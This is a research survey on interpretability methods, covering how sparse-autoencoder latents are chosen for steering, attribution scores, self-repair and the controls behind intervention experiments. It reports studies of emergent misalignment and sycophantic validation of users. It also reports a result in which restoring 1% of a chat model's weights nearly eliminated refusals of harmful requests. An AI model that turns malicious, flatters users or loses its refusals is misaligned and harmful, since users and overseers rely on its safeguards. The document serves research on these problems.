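Researchers still commonly choose latents by their activations. In a typical method described in *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), each latent's average activation over neutral texts is subtracted from its average over texts that show the behaviour, and the latents with the largest differences are used to build a steering direction. Using a few selective latents is meant to bring in less unrelated content than using the plain difference between the two sets of activation vectors. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compares its method with four existing activation-based rules, which select latents by differences in average activation, in how often they are active, or in both, or by how much information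 their activations carry about the model's behaviour. According to *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026), some researchers then steer with the shortlisted latents and keep those that work.

Most of these rules ignore the late part of the network, so they can pick a latent that detects a behaviour without influencing it, like the neuron that detected plural subjects but had no effect on the verb.

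Comparing two models is useful when fine-tuning has introduced an unwanted behaviour. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model fine-tuned on bad advice about one narrow topic starts to behave maliciously on unrelated ones. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a post from December 2025, looks for latents that became less active during such fine-tuning. The researcher took the 1,000 latents with the largest drops and steered the misaligned models with each one, using a steering vector 0.4 times the typical length of the activation vector.

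The latent that had dropped most was also the best at restoring good behaviour. Steering with it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. It is most active on the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply, and OpenAI interprets it as part of the model's helpful-assistant persona.

The rest of the ranking was less useful. The ten most effective latents ranked 1, 66, 75, 135, 249, 278, 348, 505, 860 and 950, so a shortlist of 100 would have missed seven of them. A random order would have done worse, with only one of the ten in the first 100 on average. But the spread of these ranks suggests that other effective latents may lie beyond the first 1,000.

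Many of the latents that restored good behaviour caused little misalignment when subtracted from the original model. A latent's effect in one direction, or in one model, is therefore a poor predictor of its effect in the other.

### Attribution compared with activation change

In a second post from the same month, Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested whether attribution makes a better shortlist. They studied two models.

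The first model had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. They sampled 35 pairs of completions from it, each with one aligned and one misaligned reply to the same prompt. The second model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, and they sampled 148 pairs of appropriate and undesirable replies from it. For each model, they took the 100 latents whose attribution scores differed most between the bad and good replies.

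For comparison, they took the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the problem model and a model without the problem. They then steered with every latent from both lists, subtracting its direction in the problem model to see whether behaviour improved and adding it in the well-behaved model to see whether behaviour got worse. GPT-5 graded the completions for misalignment. They also steered with random latents to see what range of effects to expect from steering alone.

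Attribution did better in both cases and in both directions. More of its latents changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger.

The same latent had the highest attribution score in both cases. When Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered the well-behaved models with it, misalignment rose by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, the largest increases from any latent on either list. The 53% is presumably in percentage points, because that model showed no misaligned behaviour before steering.

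They call the latent "provocative". The logit lens shows which words a latent promotes by comparing its direction with each token's vector in the model's final matrix. The closest tokens to this latent include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". It is most active on heated political argument, and steering with it produces incendiary text. Other latents high on the misalignment list were closest to tokens such as "murdering" and "fraudulent".

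Surprisingly, one latent drives both malice and excessive agreement. An over-the-top tone may make many kinds of reply worse, so steering strongly towards it would raise the score for any fault a grader looks for. Grading the steered replies for unrelated faults would test this.

The comparison between the two lists also has a weakness. The attribution scores came from good and bad replies by one model, while the activation differences came from two models, which may differ in ways unrelated to the behaviour. Some of attribution's advantage may therefore come from the better-matched replies. Measuring activation differences between the same pairs of replies would test this. Attribution still has the practical advantage of needing only the model with the problem.

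Dupre la Tour and Mossing think the gradient is the better guide for steering, but they didn't test this. A test would need a third list of latents, chosen by gradient. Later studies, described below, give some idea of how such a list would perform.

### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, use separate scores for what a latent responds to and what it promotes. Both scores use the latent's top 20 tokens under the logit lens.

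The input score is the fraction of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are also among these 20. A latent that activates on the word "hair" and also promotes "hair" would score high.

The output score comes from an intervention. They give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and add to the latent ten times the activation of the most active latent. Among the 20 tokens they find the one that the model now ranks highest, and compute

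P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is P after the push minus P before it. It is close to 1 if the push makes one of the latent's own tokens almost certain, and close to 0 if it doesn't.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from each layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. In the first half of the network, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third it was the other way round, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few latents scored high on both.

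Two of their examples show why this matters for steering. A layer 8 latent that is active on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of only 0.000005. Weak steering with it did nothing, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A layer 22 latent for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, steering with it turned a sentence about seeing someone into one about a girl with messy hair.

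A broader test of the output score counted how many of a latent's 20 tokens appeared in the steered text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all latents, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no improvement. Part of the gain comes from choosing later layers, where the average was already about 0.8.

This test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success both depend on the same 20 tokens. A latent that makes "hair" more likely after one prompt will probably make it more likely after others. Output scores are also better suited to latents that promote particular words. A latent that makes a model more cautious, or worse at arithmetic, may have no characteristic tokens and could score low even if it strongly affects behaviour. Attribution can handle such cases because its target can be a whole completion.

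### Predicting the effect of a push

Attribution patching estimates an effect by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient, and this estimate can also predict the effect of steering. When researchers remove a latent, the change is the latent's own activation, so the estimate depends on both the activation and the gradient. When they steer by adding the same amount of each latent's direction, the change is the same for every latent, so the ranking depends only on the gradient. This is why the gradient seems the natural score for steering and attribution the natural score for removal.

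Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared such estimates with scores based on observation alone. They used SAEs for GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B on eleven tasks, including capitals, antonyms and simple arithmetic. The target was the log-probability of the correct answer. Their main observational score was a regression coefficient, the slope of a line relating the strength of the latent's direction at the last token to the target across many prompts.

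A regression coefficient can badly mispredict the effect of steering a latent. Suppose two latents always have the same activation, but only the second affects the output. A regression on the first gives it a coefficient of 1, since the output rises whenever its activation does, but steering with it doesn't change the output. The gradient of the output with respect to the first latent is 0.

Guo and colleagues began with small pushes of only a quarter of the normal variation along the latent's direction. For each task, they steered with the ten latents that had the largest coefficients, for a total of 380 latent-task pairs. The gradient estimate had the right sign in all 380, and the median ratio of true effect to estimate was between 1.000 and 1.001. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large, and 21% to 50% had the wrong sign, depending on the model.

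Gradients measure the effect of very small changes, so the gradient's near-perfect agreement with the effects of small pushes is nearly automatic. It confirms that the code works and that the pushes were small. The pushes changed the probability of the answer by a median of only 0.02% to 0.09%, whereas anyone who steers a model wants a visible change.

The larger pushes are the more informative test. Guo and colleagues moved along each latent's direction by one, two and five times its maximum activation, this time choosing latents with FDFI, a statistical method that scores how much each latent helps to predict the answer. At one maximum activation, the gradient estimate still had the right sign for about 95% to 98% of latents, compared with 65% to 83% for the coefficient. The gradient estimate was off by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of latents, depending on the model, and for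 65% to 74% at five times the maximum. Pushes of five times the maximum also changed the model's top answer in 30% to 68% of cases.

When choosing latents, ranking them correctly matters more than estimating the exact size of their effects. The table shows in how many of 28 combinations of model and task each score ranked the most effective latent first. Random choice would succeed in about 3.3 of them on average.

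| Size of the push | Gradient | Regression coefficient | FDFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 28 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 standard deviations | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 maximum activation | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 maximum activations | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 maximum activations | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The observational scores did about as well as chance at every push size. The gradient did far better for moderate pushes but lost almost all of its advantage at five maximum activations. Output scores should be more dependable in that range because they measure the effect of an actual push instead of extrapolating from the gradient. But they need a forward pass for every latent, so it makes sense to compute them only for latents already selected using a score that takes less compute.

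Removing latents gave similar results. The gradient estimate had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases and the regression coefficient in 17% to 35%. The coefficient uses only the last token, so it predicts no effect for a latent that is active only earlier in the prompt. Guo and colleagues counted each such prediction as a wrong sign, which slightly understates regression's accuracy.

They then compared selection rules on prompts that had not been used in the attribution ranking. For each task, the researchers used each rule to choose up to ten latents and removed the whole set. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or regression coefficient in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by difference in average activation, the rule closest to common practice, in 24 of 28, but had no average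 advantage over that rule on Gemma-2-2B. They had larger effects than sets chosen by FDFI in 23 of 28, but that lead could be due to the choice of tasks. These results measure only the size of the effect on one answer, so they don't show that removing the chosen latents leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged.

### Active latents and sensitive latents

The vision study by Gu and colleagues is relevant to the choice between gradient and attribution. They steered a whole-image latent by editing latents for individual patches. After each edit, they decoded the patches into a new picture and fed it back through the network to see how far the whole-image latent had moved.

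An initial experiment tested whether attribution picks out patch latents that affect the target. Steering with the top-ranked latents changed the target by an average of 7.70, compared with 0.23 for random active latents and 0.01 for the lowest-ranked. The top latents also received larger pushes, but their effect per unit of push was still about ten times that of random active latents.

They then chose patch latents by slope alone. With small pushes, this moved the target slightly further than choosing by activation times slope. With larger pushes, the effect levelled off sooner, and when many latents were steered, more of the other whole-image latents changed too. Of 128 latents picked by slope alone, 96% were inactive everywhere in the region being edited. The two rankings can differ a good deal. For one target, the latent ranked second by activation times slope was 146th by slope.

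Gu and colleagues explain this by saying that the inactive latents represent things absent from the picture. Switching on many at once may produce activations unlike those of any real image, where gradients measured on the original no longer apply. Following the raw gradient without an SAE failed more severely. At one strength it raised the target by 342.5 inside the network, but after the picture went through the network again, the target was 18.5 lower than at the start. A direction made from 256 patch latents chosen by attribution raised it by 99.8 inside the network and by 33.9 after the second pass. Steering with the average difference between images with high and low activation, the image counterpart of a common method for language models, hardly moved the target.

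These results qualify the argument that gradients are best for steering. Gradients may be best for a small push, but a strong push seems to work better if the latent is already active. It is unclear how far this applies to language models, where researchers often steer with one latent at a time, often to introduce something that the prompt doesn't contain. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's "provocative" latent, for example, came from an attribution ranking but also had a strong effect in a model that was behaving well.

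### Steerability and the geometry of latents

After shortlisting latents, researchers still have to decide how strongly to steer with each one. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) asked whether the SAE's weights can predict the strength needed before running the model. They defined this strength as the smallest multiple of a latent's direction that raises the model's refusal rate on a set of 100 safety-related prompts by at least 10 percentage points. They also measured how crowded each latent's surroundings are by averaging the cosine similarity between its direction and the 50 nearest directions in the SAE.

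Latents in more crowded surroundings tended to have a lower steering cost. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the rank correlation between crowding and cost was −0.546 across 73 latents. In Gemma-2-2B, it was −0.288 at layer 20, −0.512 at layer 22, and close to zero at layer 24, near the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was about −0.2. In Qwen3 8B, there was no correlation among the latents that could reach the threshold. Those that couldn't reach it tended to be in more crowded surroundings, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

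The proposed mechanism is that steering a latent also pushes along the directions of its neighbours, so the effect on refusal is stronger when many of those neighbours promote refusal. For example, if two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, a push of 10 along one is also a push of 4 along the other. Consistent with this mechanism, the neighbours of easily steered latents were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction. However, Khan and colleagues computed that average from the selected latents themselves, and latents that lie close together tend to be close to their own average.

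Geometry is of limited use for choosing latents. It roughly ranks them by the steering strength they need but hardly predicts the actual strength, and a crowded latent could belong to any topic. Khan and colleagues had already selected latents by their activation on relevant prompts, then dropped those with little effect on the output. They studied only refusal, and their keyword test for it missed over 40% of refusals in a check against an independent judge. They also left side effects for later work. This is a serious gap, since a latent that needs little strength because it moves its neighbours may also be less precise.

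### Removing latents tied to a misleading cue

Removing a latent avoids having to choose a steering strength. An influential early example is SHIFT, a method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024). The task was to predict a person's profession from a short biography. A classifier trained on data in which gender and profession are correlated can learn to rely on gender, for example by treating "she" as evidence that someone is a nurse. SHIFT is designed to remove this reliance without collecting better data.

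The researchers identified the 67 latents that most affected the classifier's output. They inspected these and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, such as latents that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. Setting the 55 to zero removed nearly all of the classifier's dependence on gender. Because this can also damage the classifier's ability to identify profession, an optional last step retrains it on what remains, but most of the improvement came from the removal. Even without retraining, the result matched that of a comparison method that used labelled data to choose which latents to remove.

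Over four fifths of the latents that mattered to the classifier were ones it should not have used. An influence score can't separate these from the legitimate ones, because a latent for medical vocabulary and a latent for "she" may contribute equally. SHIFT used scores to narrow the candidates to a number people could inspect, then relied on their judgement of what each latent meant. These people knew what kind of cue to look for, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have noticed an unexpected one.

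Later studies used the same biographies to test improvements. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the general SAE with one trained for a specialized subject, which made the edits more effective. It also found that removal gave most of the benefit. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) selects latents with a sparse linear model, which needs fewer latents and much less time than SHIFT. Because these tests all use one dataset with one known cue, it is hard to say how well any of the methods would work elsewhere.

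### Steering with latents compared with simpler methods

In early 2025, Wu and colleagues reported that simpler methods control models better than steering sparse autoencoder latents does, which would limit the use of even a good way of choosing latents. In their benchmark, AxBench, a model has to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in a given concept. Another language model rates the text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The final score combines the three ratings and is zero if any of them is zero.

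Arad and colleagues reran the SAE part of the test on Gemma-2-9B and then left out latents with output scores below 0.1. The table shows their results alongside those of Wu and colleagues. LoRA trains small additional weight matrices for each concept, and ReFT-r1 learns a steering direction from labelled examples. The difference in means is the average activation vector on text about the concept minus the average on other text.

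| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latents, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents, rerun with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement from selecting better latents, but they are comparing their filtered result with the one Wu and colleagues reported. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest that the rest of the improvement could come from a different sample of instructions or from instability in the automatic ratings.

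The filter also changes which concepts are tested, because each latent in AxBench comes with a concept and leaving out the latent leaves out its concept. The filtered averages cover only concepts for which the SAE has a suitable latent, while the baselines' averages cover all of them. A fair comparison would score every method on the remaining concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, looked for better labels instead. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", whereas AxBench takes its concepts from descriptions that language models wrote after reading a latent's top examples. For every latent and tag, they measured how well the share of a post's tokens that activate the latent predicts the tag. They kept the 50 best matches among latents with an adequate output score and tuned the steering strength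 separately for each.

On several forums, latents chosen this way scored about as high as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though prompting still scored higher overall. The latents mostly closed the gap with prompting on including the concept, which suggests that the labels were right and that the remaining difference was mainly in fluency and following instructions. The two researchers describe steering as controlled damage to the model.

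The comparison with LoRA is again indirect, because nobody trained LoRA on the forum tags. Its score comes from AxBench's concepts, and the tags seem to be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on AxBench-style labels. Wu and colleagues also used one steering strength for all latents, so tuning the strengths separately probably accounts for part of the gain.

The study also complicates the case against choosing latents by activation. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, although Arad and colleagues had concluded that activations are little help in finding latents that steer well. Both findings can be right, because the activation tests differ. An input score measures whether a latent's top tokens match its logit-lens tokens, while Jørgensen and Hansen require a latent to be active across posts on a topic and mostly inactive elsewhere. A latent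 that passes this stricter test seems likely to promote the topic too. The same may not hold for behaviours such as giving bad advice, because many latents can be active for reasons unrelated to what the model does next.

A prompt is therefore simpler and better for getting a model to write about baseball. AxBench doesn't show how SAE latents compare with other methods for suppressing a behaviour or removing a misleading cue, as in the OpenAI and SHIFT experiments. SHIFT did beat an earlier concept-based method in the tests that *Decoding Dark Matter* reports. It would be useful to compare three ways to correct emergent misalignment: steering with the assistant-persona latent, instructing the misaligned model to behave well, and briefly retraining it on good advice.

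## Whether a high score shows that a unit is responsible

Researchers often score a network's hidden units, change the ones with the highest scores, and conclude from a change in behaviour that these units are responsible for it. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. A unit's score approximates what changing the unit would do to the target.
2. The effects of single units add up, so the top of the ranking is the set that matters.
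3. The altered activations stay within what the network normally produces.
4. The units serve this behaviour and little else.
5. The result holds on new inputs.

The conclusion is that reweighting changes the behaviour because the scored units produce it. If a premise is false, the behaviour may have changed for another reason.

### Predicting the effect of a change

When the late part of the network is linear and the baseline is zero, a unit's score is enough to predict the effect of multiplying its activation by any factor w. The target changes by (w − 1) × score, so halving the activation of a unit with a score of 8 lowers the target by 4.

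Real networks can come close to this for moderate changes, as the tests of conductance in GoogLeNet and of gradients for SAE latents showed, but not when a unit's effect is saturated or the change is very large. Researchers can still measure exact effects once the scores have narrowed the list, since 200 candidates need only 200 forward passes per prompt. It is harder to find which units matter together, because even the exact effects of single units may not show this.

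### Redundant units

Suppose a model has to choose "are" over "is", and the target is the difference between their logits. Neurons A and B both detect a plural subject, and a later layer adds them up but caps the sum at 1. Neuron C contributes a little separately:

target = 6 × min(A + B, 1) + C

All three activations are 1, so the target is 7.

| Neurons removed | Target |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
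| A | 7 |
| B | 7 |
| C | 6 |
| A and C | 6 |
| A and B | 1 |

Removing one neuron at a time gives A and B scores of 0 and C a score of 1. This ranks C first, although A and B together account for 6 of the 7 points. Gradient times activation gives the same scores. Integrated gradients gives 3, 3 and 1, which is the right ranking, but a researcher who tested it by removing only A would see no change and might reject it.

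Units with opposite effects can also cancel each other out. In ADAG, Arora and colleagues grouped neurons that seemed to play similar roles. With standard clustering methods, 10% to 23% of the neuron pairs within a group had opposite effects on every output measured. Scaling a whole group like this could change the outputs very little, even if every neuron in it mattered.

### Self-repair

The best reason to expect effects to add up in a transformer is that the direct contributions of all components sum to the logits through the residual stream. But removing a component also changes the input to later layers, which may compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer of a language model, another layer made up for part of the lost effect. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off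 units during training and could have led a network to develop backups.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. When each head's output was replaced with its output on unrelated text, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, in models of several sizes and families.

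The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original contribution, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with sizeable direct contributions, the contribution had no clear relation to the effect of removing the head.

Part of the repair happens without a backup component. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream makes the stream smaller, so the final normalization step scales up what is left. If the correct logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and the remainder grows by 2%, the new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for about 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from MLP neurons that normally erase some of what earlier components wrote, and erase less when the head is removed.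 A small set of neurons produces most of this effect, but the set differs between prompts.

Self-repair affects some scores more than others. A head's direct contribution does not include it. An ordinary gradient includes the response of later layers to a small change, but methods such as RelP hold the normalization constant and so omit its part of that response. Since the repair is usually incomplete, removal experiments still detect many important heads, but they are weaker evidence when they find no effect.

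### Learning scores for whole sets

A ranking could avoid these problems if it were built from the effects of sets. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn one in this way. Every unit starts with a score of 0, and each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a pair of contrasting prompts and a random number k, the number of units to keep.
2. Give each unit a mask value α = σ(score + c), choosing the constant c so that the mask values add up to k.
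3. Run the original prompt, replacing each unit's activation with α × its own value + (1 − α) × its value on the contrasting prompt.
4. Adjust the scores to increase the original answer's lead over the contrasting answer.

The same scores are used for every k, so the set for a smaller k is contained in the set for a larger one. On average, the first step of plain gradient descent gives a version of integrated gradients that puts more weight on the middle of the path. Later steps correct the ranking to account for interactions between units.

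To evaluate a ranking, the researchers keep the top k units and replace all the others with their activations on the contrasting prompt. If D_k is the resulting lead of the original answer,

faithfulness = (D_k − D_0) / (D_all − D_0)

Faithfulness is 0 when every unit is replaced and 1 when none are. CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve as the share of units kept rises from 0.1% to 100%. Ranking the units at random gives a CPR of about 0.25, because faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 only after half the units are kept.

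Rankings based on exact measurements of single units can score lower on CPR than a learned ranking. Over 12 combinations of model and task, Arora and colleagues ranked heads and MLP blocks by the effect of swapping in each one's contrasting activation, which gave an average CPR of 1.15. Ranking them by how much each restored the original answer in the contrasting run gave 0.28, hardly better than random. Restoring one component does little when the answer needs several. The learned ranking reached 2.06, or 1.33 when the researchers replaced the learning with the equivalent of its first step.

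The next table compares methods in Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell lists CPR and then compactness, both averaged over four verb-agreement and four arithmetic tasks. Compactness measures how often the model still prefers the original answer, with much more weight on small sets.

| Ranking | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × change in activation | 0.7, 0.24 | 1.5, 0.48 | 1.1, 0.45 |
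| Integrated gradients | 1.1, 0.50 | 1.5, 0.60 | 1.2, 0.57 |
| AttnLRP | 1.1, 0.44 | 1.6, 0.54 | not reported |
| Mask with a penalty on its size | 1.0, 0.44 | 4.8, 0.25 | 2.1, 0.31 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 1.4, 0.51 | 6.2, 0.56 | 5.8, 0.47 |

Matryoshka attribution has by far the highest CPR for neurons and latents, but integrated gradients is more compact for both. Drawing small values of k more often during training can make Matryoshka attribution the more compact method, but this lowers its CPR.

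A CPR of 6.2 means that the reduced model favors the original answer far more strongly than the intact model does, because the ranking drops the units that count against that answer. It doesn't mean that the result is six times as good as a CPR of 1. Fong and colleagues saw the same thing in an image classifier, where keeping about 15% of one photograph and blurring the rest gave a higher class score than the whole photograph. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness has no upper limit and that large sets dominate CPR. When they trained with a target that levels off once the right answer is clearly ahead, the average CPR for heads and blocks fell from 1.67 to 1.19, while compactness hardly changed.

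A method can even have a high CPR while missing neurons known to contribute to the answer. For the arithmetic tasks, earlier research had identified neurons in layer 18 that help compute the answer. Integrated gradients ranked these neurons highly, as did Matryoshka attribution with suitable training settings. The ordinary learned masks found them no more often than chance, even though their CPR was about three times that of integrated gradients on the same tasks.

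The ranking also depends on whether the goal is to keep a behaviour or stop it. In the invented example, the best order for keeping it is A, C, B, because B adds nothing once A is kept. Removing the first two neurons on that list would leave B in place, and the target would still be 6. A ranking meant to stop the behaviour with few removals has to put A and B first. Arora and colleagues trained rankings for both purposes and found that each did better on the test of the purpose it was trained for.

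### Activations the network never produces

Suppose a later neuron raises the target only when an earlier activation exceeds 10, and no ordinary text pushes that activation above 6. Doubling it from 6 to 12 switches the later neuron on, which changes the behaviour through a route that the network never uses on ordinary text.

An intervention is less likely to produce abnormal activations if the replacement values come from a real prompt, or if it scales activations by factors between 0 and 1. It still can, because activations that are each normal alone can form an abnormal combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that several common interventions move activations away from their natural distribution, including simple ones that shift them along the average difference between two groups. It adds that this doesn't by itself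 make the resulting claims wrong, since the shift may have no effect on later layers.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for a way to tell harmless cases from harmful ones. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but they could activate when an intervention pushed later layers out of their normal range. Liu and Chen turned the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

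One natural check measures how far the altered activation lies from real ones. On a task about "he" and "she", this did worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46, because the interventions that succeeded by the wrong route tended to be closer to real activations than the others. A better check forced every later neuron back into the range it shows in ordinary runs with the same answer and measured how much of the decision disappeared. Its AUC was at least 0.82 when the pathway was visible in individual neurons. When each neuron stayed in its range and only the combination was abnormal, the AUC on the three larger models was between 0.39 and 0.70.

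Searching for an effective intervention increases the risk. When Liu and Chen trained interventions on models with visible pathways, 81% to 100% of the successes on the "he" and "she" task depended mainly on those pathways.

The planted pathways show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, one kind of intervention relied on such neurons in about 30% of its successes on verb agreement, but the researchers had barred it from using the directions that normally carry the information. Ordinary patching therefore looks fairly safe, though the test would miss many abnormal combinations.

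Zeroing a unit can be misleading even without a hidden pathway. Rushing and Nanda zeroed an attention head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only normalization could change in response. On some tokens the correct logit rose, even though the head had been contributing positively to it.

### Whether the units serve one behaviour

Some interventions are highly selective. The neurons that Han and colleagues found for one domain of reasoning mattered much less in other domains. Arora and colleagues also applied their method to weights, to find those that make a chat model refuse harmful requests. Restoring the selected 1% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to their values before instruction training nearly eliminated refusals. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 81.0% to 79.5%, and a score for following instructions from 74.7 to 71.7. When 1% of the weights were chosen by a gradient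 method instead, the instruction-following score fell to 47.5.

This shows that one can remove refusal without much other damage, but not that refusal is located in those weights. In the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, the chosen weights were spread over most of the network and were only slightly less common in the early layers.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the place where a method locates a fact is the best place to change it. To locate facts they used causal tracing, which works in three steps:

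1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations.
2. Add noise to the subject's embeddings, so that the probability of "Seattle" collapses.
3. Copy the original activations of a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run and see how much of the probability returns.

They did this for 652 facts on which GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, answered correctly. For each fact, they then rewrote the weights of a single MLP layer to make the model give a false answer, and repeated the edit at different layers. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits should work best at the layers where tracing has the largest effect.

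Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the usual choice for such edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link between tracing and editing success was strongest when the edit was meant to restore the right answer from a noisy prompt, which is almost the same task as tracing.

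"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so, which would let an edit in one layer override information from another. The paper credits tracing with helping to show that MLP layers at the last token of the subject matter for recalling facts, but argues that tracing and editing answer different questions. Its experiment also concerns whole layers and rewritten weights, whereas reweighting can only strengthen or weaken what a unit already does. Reweighting is therefore less able than an edit to create a behaviour in a new place.

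Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with attention heads. An earlier method had picked 16 of a model's 1,024 heads because a simple classifier could tell true from false answers using their activations. It had then made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each of those heads. When Wang and Veitch repeated this with random heads, the results were much worse, which by the usual standard is evidence that the chosen heads were responsible.

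They then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, random heads did about as well as the chosen ones, and both did nearly as well as training the output weights of all the heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were just as effective, and the classifier had not done well on any of them. The chosen heads' original advantage seems to have come from the vectors, which are probably noisy for heads with little information about truth.

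The edits were less local than this suggests. Each one acted through the chosen heads, but its strength depended on the outputs of all the heads in the layer. A trained edit can also make a head do something it never did before. The result is strong evidence that making a model truthful by editing a head does not show that the head encodes truthfulness. It is less informative about removal, which tests what the head was already doing.

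Later editing methods still benefit from some kinds of localization. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (2024) uses gradient attribution to choose which parameters to edit, and found that scoring a quarter of the facts worked about as well as scoring all of them. This saves computation, but it also suggests that the chosen parameters are useful for editing facts in general. *ManiEdit* (2026) improves edits by locating the key points in the text to be learned, which doesn't involve choosing units.

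### New inputs

The refusal result held on a second set of harmful requests not used in training, where the rate of compliance rose from 27.1% to 99.3%. Rankings can also transfer between tasks. Arora and colleagues found that the same two attention heads scored highly on subtraction, ordinary addition and adding months. This supports a claim about the heads' role in arithmetic but is evidence against describing them as specific to adding months.

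Other results depend heavily on the sample. Mishra repeated the pruning of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with three different samples of scoring text. The advantage of scoring reasoning tokens over answer tokens was −7.2, 22.8 and −18.8 points, so a single sample could have favored either method. Because of self-repair, a head's average effect may also poorly predict its effect on the next prompt. Averages over many prompts can support a general claim about a unit, but explaining a particular output requires intervening on that output.

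### Why a change in behaviour is weak evidence

Pushing far enough along many different directions changes behaviour. In d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and the gradient typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, or 1/64 for a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. By the straight-line estimate, a random push therefore changes the target by about as much as a push along the gradient if it is 64 times as long, and half of all random directions move the target the desired way. The estimate breaks down for pushes this long, but they also overwhelm the original activations, which can stop almost any behaviour.

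The same is true of removal, since deleting enough units will stop a model from doing anything, including refusing or hallucinating. Searching over units, layers and strengths makes it even easier to find an intervention that works.

Researchers can test the alternative explanations with a few controls.

| Control | What to do | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random units of matched size | Change equally many random units by a similar amount | Any change this large would have the same effect |
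| Unrelated tasks | Measure other abilities under the same intervention | The units are needed for everything |
| Held-out inputs | Choose units and factors on one sample, then measure on another | The choice fits accidents of the sample |
| Graded doses | Try several factors, including some between 0 and 1 | The effect appears only at abnormal activations |
| The opposite intervention | Amplify as well as suppress, or restore the units after removing them | The intervention merely damages the network |

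A random control can mislead because most neurons are barely active on a given prompt. Deleting random ones may do almost nothing, so even a poor ranking would look good by comparison. A better control matches the high-scoring units both in number and in how much deleting them changes the layer's output. Giving the random units the same search for a good intervention can also matter a great deal, as the experiment with truthful heads showed.

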